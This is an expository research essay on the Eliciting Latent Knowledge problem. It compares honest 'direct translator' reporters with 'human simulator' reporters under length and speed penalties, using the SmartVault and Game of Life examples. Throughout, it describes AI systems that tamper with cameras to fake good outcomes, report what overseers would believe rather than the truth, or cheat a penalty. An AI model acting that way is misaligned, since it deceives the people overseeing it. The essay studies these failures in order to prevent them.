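# Human simulators and direct translators when an AI predictor reasons by search

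## The two reporters, the two penalties, and what counts as search

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows about the world, including facts that its overseers cannot observe. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out the problem for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment. The paper starts from a predictor, a model trained to forecast observations, and adds a reporter, a second module that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions in ordinary language. People have to grade the reporter's answers during training, so a reporter that works out what a person would believe, and says that, can earn the same grades as one that passes on what the predictor has inferred.

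Most of ARC's analysis assumes a predictor that runs ordinary probabilistic inference on a fixed model of the world. A more capable predictor might also search, for example by trying out explanations, simulating plans, or training a smaller model for the problem at hand. In that case, it is much less clear which kind of reporter would result from training, or whether penalizing the reporter's running time or length would help.

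The problem is still open. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which conditions a language model on the quality of the oversight it receives, describes the difficulty in ARC's original terms. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) restates it formally, using diagrams that relate an agent's training environment to the agent's own picture of the world. In a personal account of ARC's current agenda, one of its researchers still considers it a real technical problem to tell a good outcome from one faked by a hacked camera. The tool he would most like for this is a check on whether a model's output looks good for the right reasons, but work on it is mostly on hold.

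### The SmartVault

ARC's running example is the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with an array of sensors and actuators too complicated for its owner to operate. The owner can watch the room through a camera. A predictor takes the footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show if the vault carries them out. People judge samples of this forecast footage, and another model learns to predict their judgments. A planner then searches for a sequence of actions whose forecast footage this model predicts people will like. For simplicity, Christiano and colleagues suggest picturing a brute-force search.

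Some action sequences stop the robber. Others swap the diamond for a fake, or put a picture in front of the lens, and the footage looks just as good. The ratings don't distinguish between the two kinds. Where protecting the diamond is hard and faking it is easy, a thorough search may well find a way to fake it first. Extra cameras make faking harder, but a planner strong enough to fool one camera may fool several.

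But the predictor had to represent the tampering somewhere, or it could not have correctly predicted that the camera would keep showing a diamond after the diamond was gone. So the natural next step is to ask the reporter whether the diamond is still there.

### Translator and simulator

Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with a Bayes net, so that they can say precisely what an honest answer would involve. A Bayes net is a set of variables joined by arrows. Each arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it, and each variable has a rule that gives its probabilities once the variables that point to it have values. Both nets include the footage and the actions, but their other variables can differ completely. The human's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values like "in the vault" and "in the robber's bag",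 while the predictor's has a variable for every point in space, recording what is there.

The *direct translator* is the reporter ARC wants. It maps the predictor's variables onto the human's by going through the points in space to find the one with the diamond, then checking which of the human's categories that point falls under. Its answer is what the person should believe. The *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage (including the forecast part) from the predictor, runs the human's own inference on them, and reports what the person would believe after watching the video.

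An example with invented numbers shows how far apart they can be. Suppose that, for some complicated action sequence, the predictor assigns 10% to the diamond staying put while the camera works, 30% to the diamond leaving while the camera works, and 60% to the diamond leaving while the camera plays an old recording. The camera then has a 70% chance of showing a diamond. If it does, the chance that the diamond is really there is 0.10/0.70, about 14%, so the translator answers "probably not". A person who sees nothing odd in the actions might assign 50%, 49% and 1% to the same three cases. After seeing the same footage, that person would put the chance that the diamond is there at 0.50/0.51, about 98%, so the simulator answers "yes".

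The training data contains no such case, or at least none that is labeled correctly. In the baseline dataset, a weak AI runs the vault, and any tampering is clumsy enough for people to spot. A careful viewer's beliefs therefore match the truth in those episodes, so the two reporters give the same answers and get the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce. Gradient descent adjusts a network's parameters step by step to lower that loss, so the data doesn't determine which reporter it produces.

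If the people labelling the episodes make mistakes, the simulator copies those mistakes and gets a lower loss than the direct translator, instead of tying with it. ARC largely sets this problem aside. It thinks it can reduce error rates, for instance by penalizing an answer only when it is unambiguously worse than some alternative, and it regards the tie as the more fundamental obstacle.

One could also train on harder data, in which a human operates the vault, plans a trick, and labels the result with inside knowledge that a viewer lacks. But a simulator can fit those labels too, by reasoning like a better-informed human. Christiano and colleagues also consider giving the human help from AI assistants, but a simulator can likewise reason like a human who has learned whatever the assistants can teach within the training budget. In ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which offered $5,000 to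 $50,000 for new training strategies, the organisers said they suspected that better data could not solve ELK alone, and that the loss would need a term that depends on the model's structure as well as its behaviour.

### Charging for length and for time

The simplest way to add such a term is a penalty:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

The number λ (lambda) sets the penalty's weight; ARC's sample code uses 0.1. If the two reporters have equal answer loss, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty because its total loss is lower.

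A *simplicity penalty* rises with the length of the reporter's description. ARC's code approximates this length with the squared L2 norm, the sum of the squared parameters. This is crude, since small weights do not guarantee a short description, and ARC doubts that it is the most realistic choice. A *speed penalty* rises with the computation the reporter uses per answer. The sample code runs the reporter and times it. In practice, one would calculate the running time from the architecture and the input, so that the penalty is smooth enough for gradient descent. The penalty only has an effect if the parameters control how long the reporter runs.

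The two charges can pull in opposite directions. A huge lookup table is long and fast; a short program may run for a week.

The formula also shows how much labelling error a penalty can absorb. Say the translator pays an average loss of ε for contradicting mistaken labels, which the simulator avoids by copying them. The translator still comes out ahead as long as

ε < λ × (simulator's penalty − translator's penalty)

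If λ is 0.1 and the gap between the penalties is 0.2 (again, invented numbers), the translator tolerates any ε below 0.02. If the gap is negative, the translator loses even with perfect labels. We can't simply raise λ, because a reporter that says "yes" to everything is short and fast, and it beats the other two when λ is large enough.

The outcome therefore depends on the sign of the gap, and ARC gives an initial intuition for why each penalty might favor the translator. Under a simplicity penalty, the simulator has to contain the whole human model, including every concept and the relationships among them, along with a method of inference, while the translator only needs to specify where each human concept sits in the predictor's net. Under a speed penalty, the simulator has to run inference through the human model to answer even one question, while the translator can look up the result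 of inference the predictor has already done. Training a separate reporter for a single type of question, such as where diamonds are, should increase both differences, because the translator then needs only a few concepts while the simulator still needs nearly all of the human model.

Neither intuition holds for every predictor, because translation can be both longer and slower than imitation when the predictor is large enough. The speed argument also assumes that the predictor's state already contains the answer in a form that can be looked up. Whether it does depends on how the predictor arrived at its beliefs.

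### What a predictor can search

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. By this definition, whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal algorithm and can't be determined from its behaviour alone. A bottle cap, for example, reliably keeps water in a bottle but does no search. Likewise, a predictor that searches and one that relies on memorised patterns could produce identical footage and differ only in their internals, which a reporter has to examine.

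The essay *searching for searching for search* points out that search has no agreed definition. This report uses a loose one, in which a system searches when it generates candidates, tests them, and keeps those that pass or score best. This is slightly wider than Hubinger and colleagues' definition because a plain pass-or-fail test counts. The type of candidate makes a large difference to ELK.

- They can be possible worlds. Each candidate is a full account of what happened in the vault, and the predictor keeps every account that fits the footage, weighted by its probability. When Christiano and colleagues want the simplest picture of inference, they describe a model that lists all of them.
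- They can be hidden causes: the software flaw behind a frozen image, or the plaintext behind an encrypted message. Here one good candidate may be enough, and it can be cheap to check and practically impossible to find.
- They can be plans, each one tested by running it through a model of the world. The SmartVault's planner does this outside the predictor. ARC also imagines a predictor that plans internally, using a model of its own to choose which calculations to carry out on a kind of scratchpad so that its forecast comes out right. A model that the predictor contains or builds, and consults in this way, is an *inner model*.
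- They can be models. Gradient descent searches for these when it trains the predictor in the first place. But a predictor might do it too. ARC's example is one that has worked out what objects are in the scene and then trains a special-purpose model to simulate their interactions faster.

Christiano and colleagues concede in a footnote that optimization is not limited to the last two items, although the first two look like plain reasoning. Running a Bayes net forwards is easy because you start at the top and sample each variable in turn. Running it backwards, from footage to its causes, means finding the explanations that fit best, and practical methods do this by improving a guess. So every predictor in their report that does inference in a Bayes net is already optimizing.

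ARC wants to single out predictors whose optimization poses an ELK problem of its own, presumably because it learns new models that may be opaque. A search over worlds produces probabilities for variables the trained network already had, so a translator can learn once, during training, which of them mean "diamond". But when the predictor searches over models, it creates new variables, possibly different ones for each input, that a dictionary learned in training doesn't cover. The reporter would need to produce a new dictionary each time, and could do so by training a new human simulator (ARC's "meta-human-simulator").

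ARC expects most other reasoning to fall on the easier side. A predictor that makes logical deductions, even with clever heuristics for choosing the next one, should behave much like one that does approximate inference. Planning with an inner model is harder to classify. The inner model's variables may stay the same from one input to the next, as in ordinary inference, but ARC groups this case with training new models and says it has not worked out how to treat the two in a unified way.

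### Half the difficulty, or a twentieth

Against this background, ARC divides ELK into two parts. *Ontology identification* covers predictors that do inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds somehow to the human's, and the challenge is to find the correspondence. (An ontology here is the set of things and properties that a model uses to describe the world.) In the textbook mismatch, the predictor represents the world as atoms and the human thinks in solid objects. Christiano and colleagues worry more about messy mismatches that no one could describe as a simple change in the level of description. *Learned optimization* covers predictors that build new models, pursue goals in their reasoning, or contain some internal competition.

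The authors do not claim much precision for this division. They call the two parts genres of counterexample, and they distrust research that assumes one is solved in order to work on the other. They do not know whether ontology identification makes up "50% or 5%" of the remaining difficulty. Learned optimization might be straightforward once ontology identification, the simpler part, is solved, or it might be most of the problem.

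Christiano and colleagues put ontology identification first because it looked like the base case, which a recursive method needs. That order was sensible, but it left their treatment of learned optimization thin. The prize notice advised entrants not to worry about predictors that had learned optimization other than inference, though it did ask them to consider whether their own training schemes might create some. Christiano and colleagues think the methods they would try in practice, if someone handed them a powerful AI tomorrow, might plausibly work for ontology identification but would almost certainly break down for large enough models with learned optimization. If the 5% figure is nearer the truth, the best-developed arguments about the two penalties cover only a small part of the problem.

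### Knowing, and having computed

All of this assumes that we can say what the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues list features that together would make it hard to deny that a model knew a better answer than the one it gave, but they don't define knowledge.

The question must be about something definite in the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, and the two answers must be very different. The thing in question must have observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model must understand how people talk about it well enough to answer correctly wherever people can judge for themselves. The fact must also matter for the training loss. Some feature inside the model must track the fact robustly, and this tracking must be part of why the loss is low. Finally, on the particular input, the same feature must be why the model's output fits the real world better than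 a world where the stated answer was true.

The authors say that these conditions are not necessary for knowledge and that they cannot test them in an arbitrary case. Their defence is that current proposals fail in cases where nobody would argue about the word "knowledge". A question can also have a definite answer that people cannot find. According to one reply to readers under ARC's announcement of the report, it can be unambiguous whether the diamond stayed in the room even when no action open to a human would reveal the answer.

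Another exchange there concerns a vault whose camera and controls connect only to a box that simulates what a person would expect to see. A commenter argued that a predictor modelling this state no longer has latent knowledge of the deception, since its forecasts are the same as for a vault that had not been tampered with. The reply was that the model had this knowledge earlier, because it brought the tampering about and had to reason about how the tampering would work to predict the transition into that state. On this view, a model's latent knowledge includes what it worked out on the way to its prediction. A system that searches works out a great deal this way, mostly about candidates it then rejects.

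A planner may compute facts about the vault while testing plans it rejects, and ARC's causal condition only sometimes supports counting them as knowledge. Suppose a planner tries a thousand action sequences and keeps number 617. While testing number 212, it computed that a power surge would freeze the camera, and it rejected the plan because the surge would also unlock the door. "The door is unlocked" describes only what would follow from a plan that nobody will carry out, but "a surge freezes this camera" is about the actual vault, and the owner would want to know it. If the planner would have chosen number 212 but for something it computed there, that computation affected the result and can reasonably be counted as knowledge. If number 212 would have been rejected anyway, the discovery about the camera made no difference on this input, and the criteria don't settle whether the planner knows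 it.

Rejected explanations are a different case, because a predictor can learn something true by rejecting a false one. For example, if it rejects "the robber looped the footage" because the clock in the picture keeps running, it learns that the camera isn't showing looped footage.

In practice, a reporter may not have access to the candidates that the search rejected. In ARC's sample code, it receives only the question and a single sampled description of the world. Traces of rejected candidates may survive elsewhere in the network, but they might not be readable. *Searching for Search* suggests that the candidates a network evaluates may be compressed pointers into its internal ontology, and that more compressed pointers are harder to tell from noise. A translator that can read only the final state would have to repeat part of the search to answer a question about plan 212, and a speed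 penalty would increase with every step it repeated.

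## A predictor that lists every possible world

A reporter can most easily access what a search has found when the predictor keeps every candidate that passes its test and assigns each a probability. Christiano and colleagues describe such a predictor in enough detail to write it as code. Its world is the Game of Life, John Conway's grid of square cells, each either alive or dead. A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives to the next step, a dead cell with exactly three comes alive, and every other cell is dead at the next step. These rules involve no randomness, so the starting grid determines every later grid.

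The people in this world see only the number of live cells in each 1,000 by 1,000 square, not the cells themselves, and they explain changes in these counts with a few kinds of object. An object of type A has a count of four and stays put. Type D has a count of five and moves diagonally, so if one is at (4, 10) at time 30, people expect it at (5, 11) at time 34. Players of the game would recognise these as the "block" and the "glider", respectively. Anything more confusing is either "active", meaning it grows and shrinks at random, or "stable". People also have rules of thumb for how objects arise, such as a 2% chance per step that an active region emits a D.

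The predictor has learned the real rules, and it makes a forecast in four steps.

1. It lists every history of the grid that obeys the rules, each with a prior probability.
2. It works out which counts each history would have produced so far, and sets the history's probability to zero if they differ from the observed counts.
3. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
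4. It draws one of the surviving histories at random and reads off the future counts.

This is the simplest form of search over possible worlds. The program is only a few lines long, but nobody could run it because a single block of a million cells has 2^1,000,000 possible starting arrangements, a number with more than 300,000 digits.

### One wall, four histories

A small example with invented numbers shows what the two reporters do with the list. Suppose a block can have only four histories, and the first two counts are both 400. "Soup" is a region of cells that keeps changing.

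| What is in the block | Counts in frames 1, 2 and 3 | Prior | After two frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wall of cells that never change | 400, 400, 400 | 4% | 16% |
| Soup that holds its count steady | 400, 400, 400 | 16% | 64% |
| A wall that a glider hits after frame 2 | 400, 400, 437 | 5% | 20% |
| Ordinary soup | 400, 423, 391 | 75% | 0% |

The steady soup comes from *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier version of the example that grew out of a week's work with Christiano. Its observers get one count for every block of 10 million by 10 million cells, so a lot can happen that the counts don't show. They rely on a thick wall to protect a glider from interference. An adversary turns part of the wall into soup that regulates its own count, and can then reach the glider while the wall still looks intact.

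Now someone asks how likely it is that the wall is still there in frame 3. The translator looks up which cells make up a wall. It then checks whether those cells are in the right place in frame 3 of each surviving history, and adds up the probabilities of the histories where they are. The total is 16%.

The simulator goes through the same histories but reduces each one to its counts. For each set of counts, it runs the human's inference by listing the possible histories of objects, discarding those that don't fit the counts, and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Suppose a person who sees 400 three times is 99% sure of the wall, and a person who sees the count jump to 437 is 1% sure. The simulator weights these beliefs by the predictor's probabilities and answers 0.80 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.01, or about 79%. The predictor's list included the 64% for steady soup, but when the simulator reduced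 the histories to counts, it could no longer distinguish steady soup from other histories with the same counts.

In this example, people and cameras are outside the grid. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* gives this as a reason to expect the real problem to be harder.

### Where the costs cross

Both reporters go through the same list, so the comparison comes down to what they do with each history.

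The translator has to store the pattern of cells for each object, so its length grows in proportion to n, the number of cells in the pattern. The simulator stores how objects behave, such as how fast they move and what happens when they collide. A travelling pattern of a million cells may need hardly more of these rules than a pattern of five cells, so Christiano and colleagues assume that this description grows more slowly than n.

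Christiano and colleagues make a similar argument about time. The translator compares every cell of the pattern with the grid, which takes time proportional to n. The simulator's slowest step is checking whether the counts fit a given history of objects. They assume that people who care about larger objects observe the world more coarsely, so the time for this check also grows more slowly than n.

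As an illustration, let the translator cost n units and the simulator 10,000 + 10√n, whether the units measure length or time.

| Cells in the pattern | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,316 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 |
| 11,050 | 11,050 | 11,051 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 13,162 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

The simulator and the translator need equal amounts of computation near n = 11,050. Below that, either penalty favours the translator. At a million cells, the simulator needs one-fiftieth as much computation as the translator, so both penalties favour the simulator.

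The crossing point depends almost entirely on the fixed 10,000, which stands for the computation needed to reason like a person at all. If that figure were a billion, the crossing point would be just over a billion cells. The figure could be very large, because the analysis includes the computation needed to check one history of objects but not the number of histories in the human model. If each of a hundred places holds one of seven kinds of object, there are already about 10^84 arrangements. Christiano and colleagues agree that exact inference in the human's model is implausible, since the world is full of exponentially hard inference problems. Their counterexample only requires the problems that come up in training to be fairly easy. If those problems are hard, the translator might gain an advantage by reusing the predictor's work.

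The assumption about the translator's time looks weaker to me than the one about its length, because exact matching is not the only way to recognise a pattern.

 

If a wrong pattern differs from the right one in 1% of its cells, the probability that a thousand randomly chosen cells all match is only about 1 in 23,000. A translator that spot-checks this way takes the same time on patterns of any size, but makes a few errors. Spot checks work here because every cell of a Life object provides some evidence. In a predictor with 10^13 variables, the size Christiano and colleagues mention, answering almost any question might instead require many of the variables, and no small sample would be enough.

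A preference for shorter reporters is harder to defend. The same paper describes adding layers between the human's physics and the predictor's: rigid bodies, then molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each layer lengthens the function needed to compute the number of people in a room from the predictor's variables, while the human's model stays the same size. This is true even for a reporter that answers only that question. The paper acknowledges that the example isn't very realistic and that physics can't supply layers forever, but suggests that translation may already be complicated for existing neural networks.

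*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* reaches the same result with a different argument. A system that answers people's questions has to learn the human model, because the questions use that model's terms, and it has to learn the real rules to forecast well. Once it has learned both, simulation needs only a little extra code to connect them, whereas translation also needs a dictionary.

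### A human who learns from machines

One reader of ARC's report objected that the human's model doesn't stay the same size if AI assistants teach the person whom the simulator imitates. A larger predictor comes with a larger computing budget, so the assistants can teach the person more, and imitating that person then takes more computation.

In the illustration, this replaces the fixed 10,000 with a quantity that grows with n. If it grows as 2n, the simulator's line always stays above the translator's. If it levels off at a million, the lines cross near n = 1,010,000, so the objection only postpones the problem.

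In its reply, ARC agreed that the point applies to both penalties but expected it to help more with the time penalty. It seems possible to keep producing questions that take more and more computation. It is less clear that the length of what people can learn keeps growing, because there may be a limit to the best theory humans could reach by doing science. The assistants would also probably share most of their parameters with the predictor, since separate ones would make training much more expensive, and in that case they would add little that the predictor doesn't already contain. Computation is easier to scale up because ruling out bad reporters may take relatively few high-quality examples, so the trainers can use far more computation on each one than the model does. ARC described these as differences of degree and said it had no strong view.

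The objection also holds only if human learning keeps pace with the predictor, and Christiano and colleagues give a reason to doubt that it will. They compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. The explanatory model could well cost much more to train. If so, developers can make more progress on prediction than on understanding with the same budget, and the gap can widen as the budget grows.

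### Charging a reporter for fitting many predictors

Neither penalty so far depends on the predictor's internal workings. Leo Gao, another alignment researcher, argued that training methods that ignore these workings can't reliably find the translator in the worst case. Two predictors can forecast the same footage even if only one of them computes that the diamond is gone, so the right reporter for one can be the wrong reporter for the other. A commenter doubted part of this argument, saying that a translator moved to a different predictor would probably produce gibberish rather than a human simulator's answers.

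Christiano and colleagues propose a penalty that rises with the logarithm of the number of predictors that a reporter works well with. The penalty is meant to count against the simulator, which reads only the variables that hold the footage and so gives sensible answers with any predictor that stores footage in the same way. A translator might detect a diamond by testing whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, so it would produce gibberish with a predictor that uses those variables for something else.

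Nobody can count those predictors directly. Instead, the algorithm starts from the real predictor and uses gradient descent to look for a simpler one that still fits the reporter's answers. If R is the reporter's length, P the predictor's length, and A the length of the simplest predictor that fits, the penalty is roughly

R + (P − A)

Suppose, with invented figures, that P is 1,000 and the translator has length 300. The translator's dictionary only makes sense for a predictor much like the real one, so A is 900 and the penalty is 400. The simulator has length 200, but a predictor of length 100 can produce footage that suits it, so A is 100 and the penalty is 1,100. The translator is longer but has the lower penalty, because its dictionary also describes much of the predictor.

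But A can't be larger than P, so the method can offset a difference in length only if that difference is smaller than the predictor. If P is 50 and the reporters' lengths stay the same, the translator's penalty is at least 300 and the simulator's is at most 250.

Christiano and colleagues make the same point with a cheating reporter. It memorises a description of the predictor and checks one detail of it before each answer. If the detail is wrong, the reporter outputs nonsense. Otherwise it answers as the human simulator would. This reporter works with exactly one predictor and needs hardly any extra time. Its only real drawback is the length of the memorised description, which is small when the predictor is short.

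The Life predictor is short in this way because it applies the same few rules to every cell of every history. A larger grid makes it run longer but adds little to its program. The same is true of brute-force search in general, because the program only has to specify what to generate and how to test it. If the objects are large enough, all three penalties can fail at once against such a predictor.

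A realistic predictor would also need a prior over starting conditions. That prior can't be short if some of the worlds contain people, because it has to include whatever the predictor knows about human psychology. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, though they don't consider the matter completely settled. Both reporters describe how people answer questions, so both help equally to compress the human part of the predictor, and the rest of the predictor still has to make up the difference.

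The simplest predictor that fits may be certain that nothing interesting ever happens, which makes it easy to agree with, so the test must also compare conditional probabilities. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* describes a similar problem. If a map from real grids to human objects is trained to give the same result whether it is applied before or after a step forward in time, it can satisfy this requirement perfectly by turning every grid into an empty one. A reporter could also lower its penalty by making the search for a simpler predictor intractable.

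Even so, ARC saw significant promise in the method when the reporter is much less complex than the predictor, which it thought was the typical case. A year later, ARC's *Finding gliders in the game of life* tried a different approach on the same toy world. It looks for the "reason" behind particular correlations in a model's output and uses that to locate the gliders inside the model.

### Can translation be harder than prediction?

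ARC wants a method that works in the worst case, even if translation is arbitrarily complex. Alignment researcher Abram Demski pointed out that ELK would be intractable in that case. Someone therefore has to show that a correct translation can't be too complex. Whether that is possible depends on how much the translator has to report, and Demski distinguishes three levels of difficulty.

At level 3, the hardest, the translator has to report everything that follows from the predictor's state, including what follows only with some probability. If the predictor represents how a row of dominoes is arranged, the translator has to report how they will fall, whether or not the predictor computed this.

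Level 2 covers only information that a feasible amount of further computation can extract. For example, an encrypted copy of a book on sorting algorithms doesn't give its owner usable knowledge of sorting. Demski provisionally defines this kind of knowledge using programs that read a full record of the predictor's run and output two bits. The first bit indicates whether the program can settle the question in this case, and the second gives the answer. If the program has length K and runs for time T, the predictor has "L-knowledge" of the answer when K + log T < L. Such a program may take little computation to run and still be very hard to find.

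At level 1, the predictor also has to know that it knows. Demski imagines someone who believes that water consists of tiny demons but whose predictions all agree with chemistry. A slightly different version of this person could report the chemistry, but the actual person doesn't know that. Demski has no formal definition for this level. Deceiving someone seems to require knowing that one could have told the truth, so a method that worked only at level 1 might still eliminate deception. The level 1 requirement might also limit how hard the translator is to find.

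The argument that a translator may need to be arbitrarily complex rests on the range of questions people can ask. A predictor may represent where the diamond and the walls are without having computed whether the diamond is inside the walls, so the translator has to calculate that itself, and other questions need longer calculations. Any single question can be broken into smaller ones that can be answered directly from the predictor's state, and adding up the computation they take gives a bound for that question. But this doesn't give one bound that covers all questions. In Life, no algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will eventually die out.

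Christiano replied that a translator can grow without limit and still be small compared with the predictor, for instance if it always has 0.1% of the predictor's complexity. He relies on ARC's condition that a model knows a fact only if it uses the fact to lower its loss. Under that condition, he sees some hope that the translator needn't be more complex than the part of the predictor that makes the predictions, plus a term that depends only on the human's model. The question about dying out then matters only if the predictor has somehow used the answer.

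A critic objected that this condition excludes too much. Once the predictor concludes that a screen covers the camera, events behind the screen no longer affect its loss, so it would not count as knowing about them. The table of four histories has the same problem. The wall and the steady soup produce identical counts, and if their counts never diverged, the split between 16% and 64% would make no difference to any forecast. Under Christiano's condition, the predictor counts as knowing the split only if the soup has some later effect, such as letting an intruder through to the glider.

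### The bound for length and for time

Christiano's reply refers to complexity in general, but his bound works differently for length and for running time. The following test and its figures are invented for illustration. Suppose the predictor's program takes 500 bits and the human's model takes 10,000. The object is a pattern of a million cells, with no repetition that would shorten a list of the cells.

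A translator that stores the pattern needs about a million bits, but the bound is only 10,500. A translator can come close to the bound if it instead stores the human's description of how the object behaves and searches all patterns of a million cells for one that behaves that way under the predictor's rules. Christiano and colleagues consider a similar idea, in which the reporter specifies only that diamond is rare, hard and sparkly, and then looks for an arrangement of particles that fits. It is difficult to write a description that excludes the human simulator. In Life, for example, the steady soup would fit a description of a wall that used only counts.

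So the bound on length may hold if the translator is allowed to search. But a simplicity penalty could still favour the simulator, which needs little beyond the 10,000-bit human model.

For running time, the translator that stores the pattern does much better. Suppose that each history covers a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 cells for 1,000 steps. The predictor computes 10^11 cell states per history, and the translator looks at a million of them, or 0.001%. It stays well within the bound, since it reads only cells that the predictor has already computed. The simulator takes 20,000 units, which is one-fiftieth as much computation as the translator uses. Christiano's bound would show that anyone who can run the predictor can also run a translator, which matters a great deal for whether ELK is solvable, but it doesn't make the translator faster than the simulator.

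The translator that searches may have to try 2^1,000,000 patterns, which is still less work than the predictor does if it lists all 2^100,000,000 starting grids. If the predictor reached the same forecasts by a shortcut, it would run for far less time, but the translator's search would take as long as before, so the translator's work would no longer be bounded by the predictor's.

Demski's measure gives the two translators almost the same score, because it adds length to the logarithm of time. The stored pattern scores about 1,000,020 and the search a little over 1,010,500, but only the stored pattern gives an answer in a practical amount of time. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a reporter could do a long computation once, before it is given the situation it has to describe, instead of repeating it for every answer. That would help if the search were merely slow, but it takes 2^1,000,000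 steps, which is too many to run even once.

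## A predictor that searches for a hidden cause it can check

The Game of Life predictor goes through every possible history. A more practical predictor would search for one explanation that fits the footage and stop when it found one. Some explanations are very hard to find but very easy to confirm. Finding the combination of a safe, for example, may take a million tries, but checking it takes only one. A combination, an encryption key, or the sequence of commands that breaks into a camera is a *witness*, an object that is much easier to check than to find.

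If a witness is still in the predictor's state, a direct translator can read it, while a human simulator has to repeat the search. Christiano and colleagues hoped that a speed penalty could turn this difference in computation into a lasting advantage for the translator, one that might even grow with the size of the predictor. They thought the counterexample, in which training poses only fairly easy problems, left much more hope than their earlier counterexamples.

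### Vulnerability 9

In their example, a human operates the SmartVault and tries to fool the people watching. Suppose there are a hundred flaws in the camera's software that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and builds a plan around flaw 9. An observer who sees the same actions and footage thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. The operator, who knows about the tampering, labels the episode, so a reporter that imitates the observer gets it wrong.

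A more thorough simulator, which still reasons in the observer's terms but goes through all hundred flaws, answers correctly because it recognises at number 9 what the actions are doing. Checking a hundred flaws takes only about 33 times as long as checking three. The simulator doesn't have to do better than the predictor. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will look normal, it must have identified the flaw, and Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator's best effort will then identify it too. If the predictor missed the flaw, the translator also gets the question wrong, so it has no advantage over the simulator in these episodes.

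This argument holds only if the simulator's search is short. Suppose the break-in uses five of the hundred flaws in a particular order. There are about nine billion such sequences. If each takes 100,000 steps to test, testing them all takes about 9 × 10^14 steps, while someone who already has the right sequence can confirm it in 100,000.

The vault's own actions are not an ideal place to hide such a sequence, though. The predictor and the reporter both receive the actions, so either could simulate their effect on the camera's software without guessing the operator's intent. A search is harder to avoid when the cause is missing from the input, as when a thief installed malware before the recording began.

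Encryption is the clearest case. If a person encrypts some text, an identical person who sees only the result would need exponentially long to work out what it says. Suppose the early footage shows an encrypted note telling an accomplice whether to swap the diamond for a fake. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 × 10^12 possible values, so at 1,000 steps per key, a full search takes about 10^15 steps. Trying the correct key takes only 1,000 steps, and the readable text it produces confirms that the key is right. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values, too many for any predictor to find the right one by trial.

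### One hard question in ten thousand

How often would such questions have to come up? In the following illustration, the simulator takes 10^9 steps on an easy question and 10^15 on a hard one. The translator takes 10^10 on either, because it has to read a lot of the predictor's state but never has to search. If a fraction p of the questions are hard, the simulator's average is

(1 − p) × 10^9 + p × 10^15

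With no hard questions, the simulator is ten times as fast as the translator. With one hard question in 10,000, the simulator's average rises to about 1.01 × 10^11, and the translator is ten times as fast. The two are equally fast when p is about 9 in a million.

That seems easy to arrange. Nine or ten hard questions in a training set of a million would be enough to tip the average.

But the simulator can skip the search on hard questions and get a few answers wrong. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, one question in 10,000 is hard, and the speed penalty is 0.00001 per billion steps.

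| Reporter | Average steps | Wrong answers | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator | 10 billion | none | 0.00010 |
| Simulator that always searches | 101 billion | none | 0.00101 |
| Simulator that gives up | 1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.00011 |

The translator has the lowest loss, but its lead over the simulator that gives up is only 0.00001. If the speed penalty were twice as large, the translator's loss would be 0.00020 and the simulator's would be 0.00012. The lead would also disappear if people mislabelled more than one question in 100,000 in a way that the simulator copied.

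Making hard questions more common solves this. If they make up 1% of the data, a simulator that gives up on them loses 0.01, and the translator stays ahead as long as the penalty is below about 0.0011 per billion steps. So a share of 9 in a million is only enough to beat a simulator that tries to answer every question. A trainer who wanted a comfortable margin would need a much larger share.

### Setting the puzzles

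The puzzles also have to be of the right difficulty. Christiano and colleagues point out that a hard case based on encryption could be too hard for both reporters, which would give the translator no advantage. The predictor must be able to solve the puzzle, and solving it must improve the forecast. If the encrypted note has no effect on later footage, training gives the predictor no incentive to spend 10^15 steps decrypting it.

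People also have to label the answers, which they can do because whoever encrypts the note already has the plaintext. Encrypting a note takes much less computation than recovering it by search, so a trainer can produce any number of hard questions with known answers. But people can only set puzzles that they understand themselves.

Christiano and colleagues had no general recipe for such data. If they had to train a reporter for a powerful AI at short notice, they would ask highly skilled people to invent questions case by case. The questions should take a bad reporter as much computation as possible to answer, but be easy for a reporter with access to what really happened.

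They add a condition that is harder to meet. Translation must save at least as much time as any other change to the simulator would.

### A simulator with a hint

One such change is to let the simulator look up the witness. This hybrid reporter finds where the predictor stores the cause, recognises it as "vulnerability 9" or as the key to the note, and confirms that it works. It then reasons as a person would if told about the cause. Suppose reading the witness and doing the inference together take 3 × 10^9 steps on every question, easy or hard. The hybrid then gets every training question right in less than a third of the translator's time. With the penalty used in the table, its loss is 0.00003 and the translator's is 0.00010.

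A witness can be short, such as a 40-bit key or an ordered sequence of five flaws, which takes about 33 bits. The diamond's location may be spread over a large part of a predictor with 10^13 variables. If so, the witness may be the easiest hint to read from the predictor's state, and a speed penalty favors a reporter that reads it and ignores the rest. But if the predictor kept a tidy record of where every object was, the diamond's location would be the quickest hint, and a reporter that used it would be a translator.

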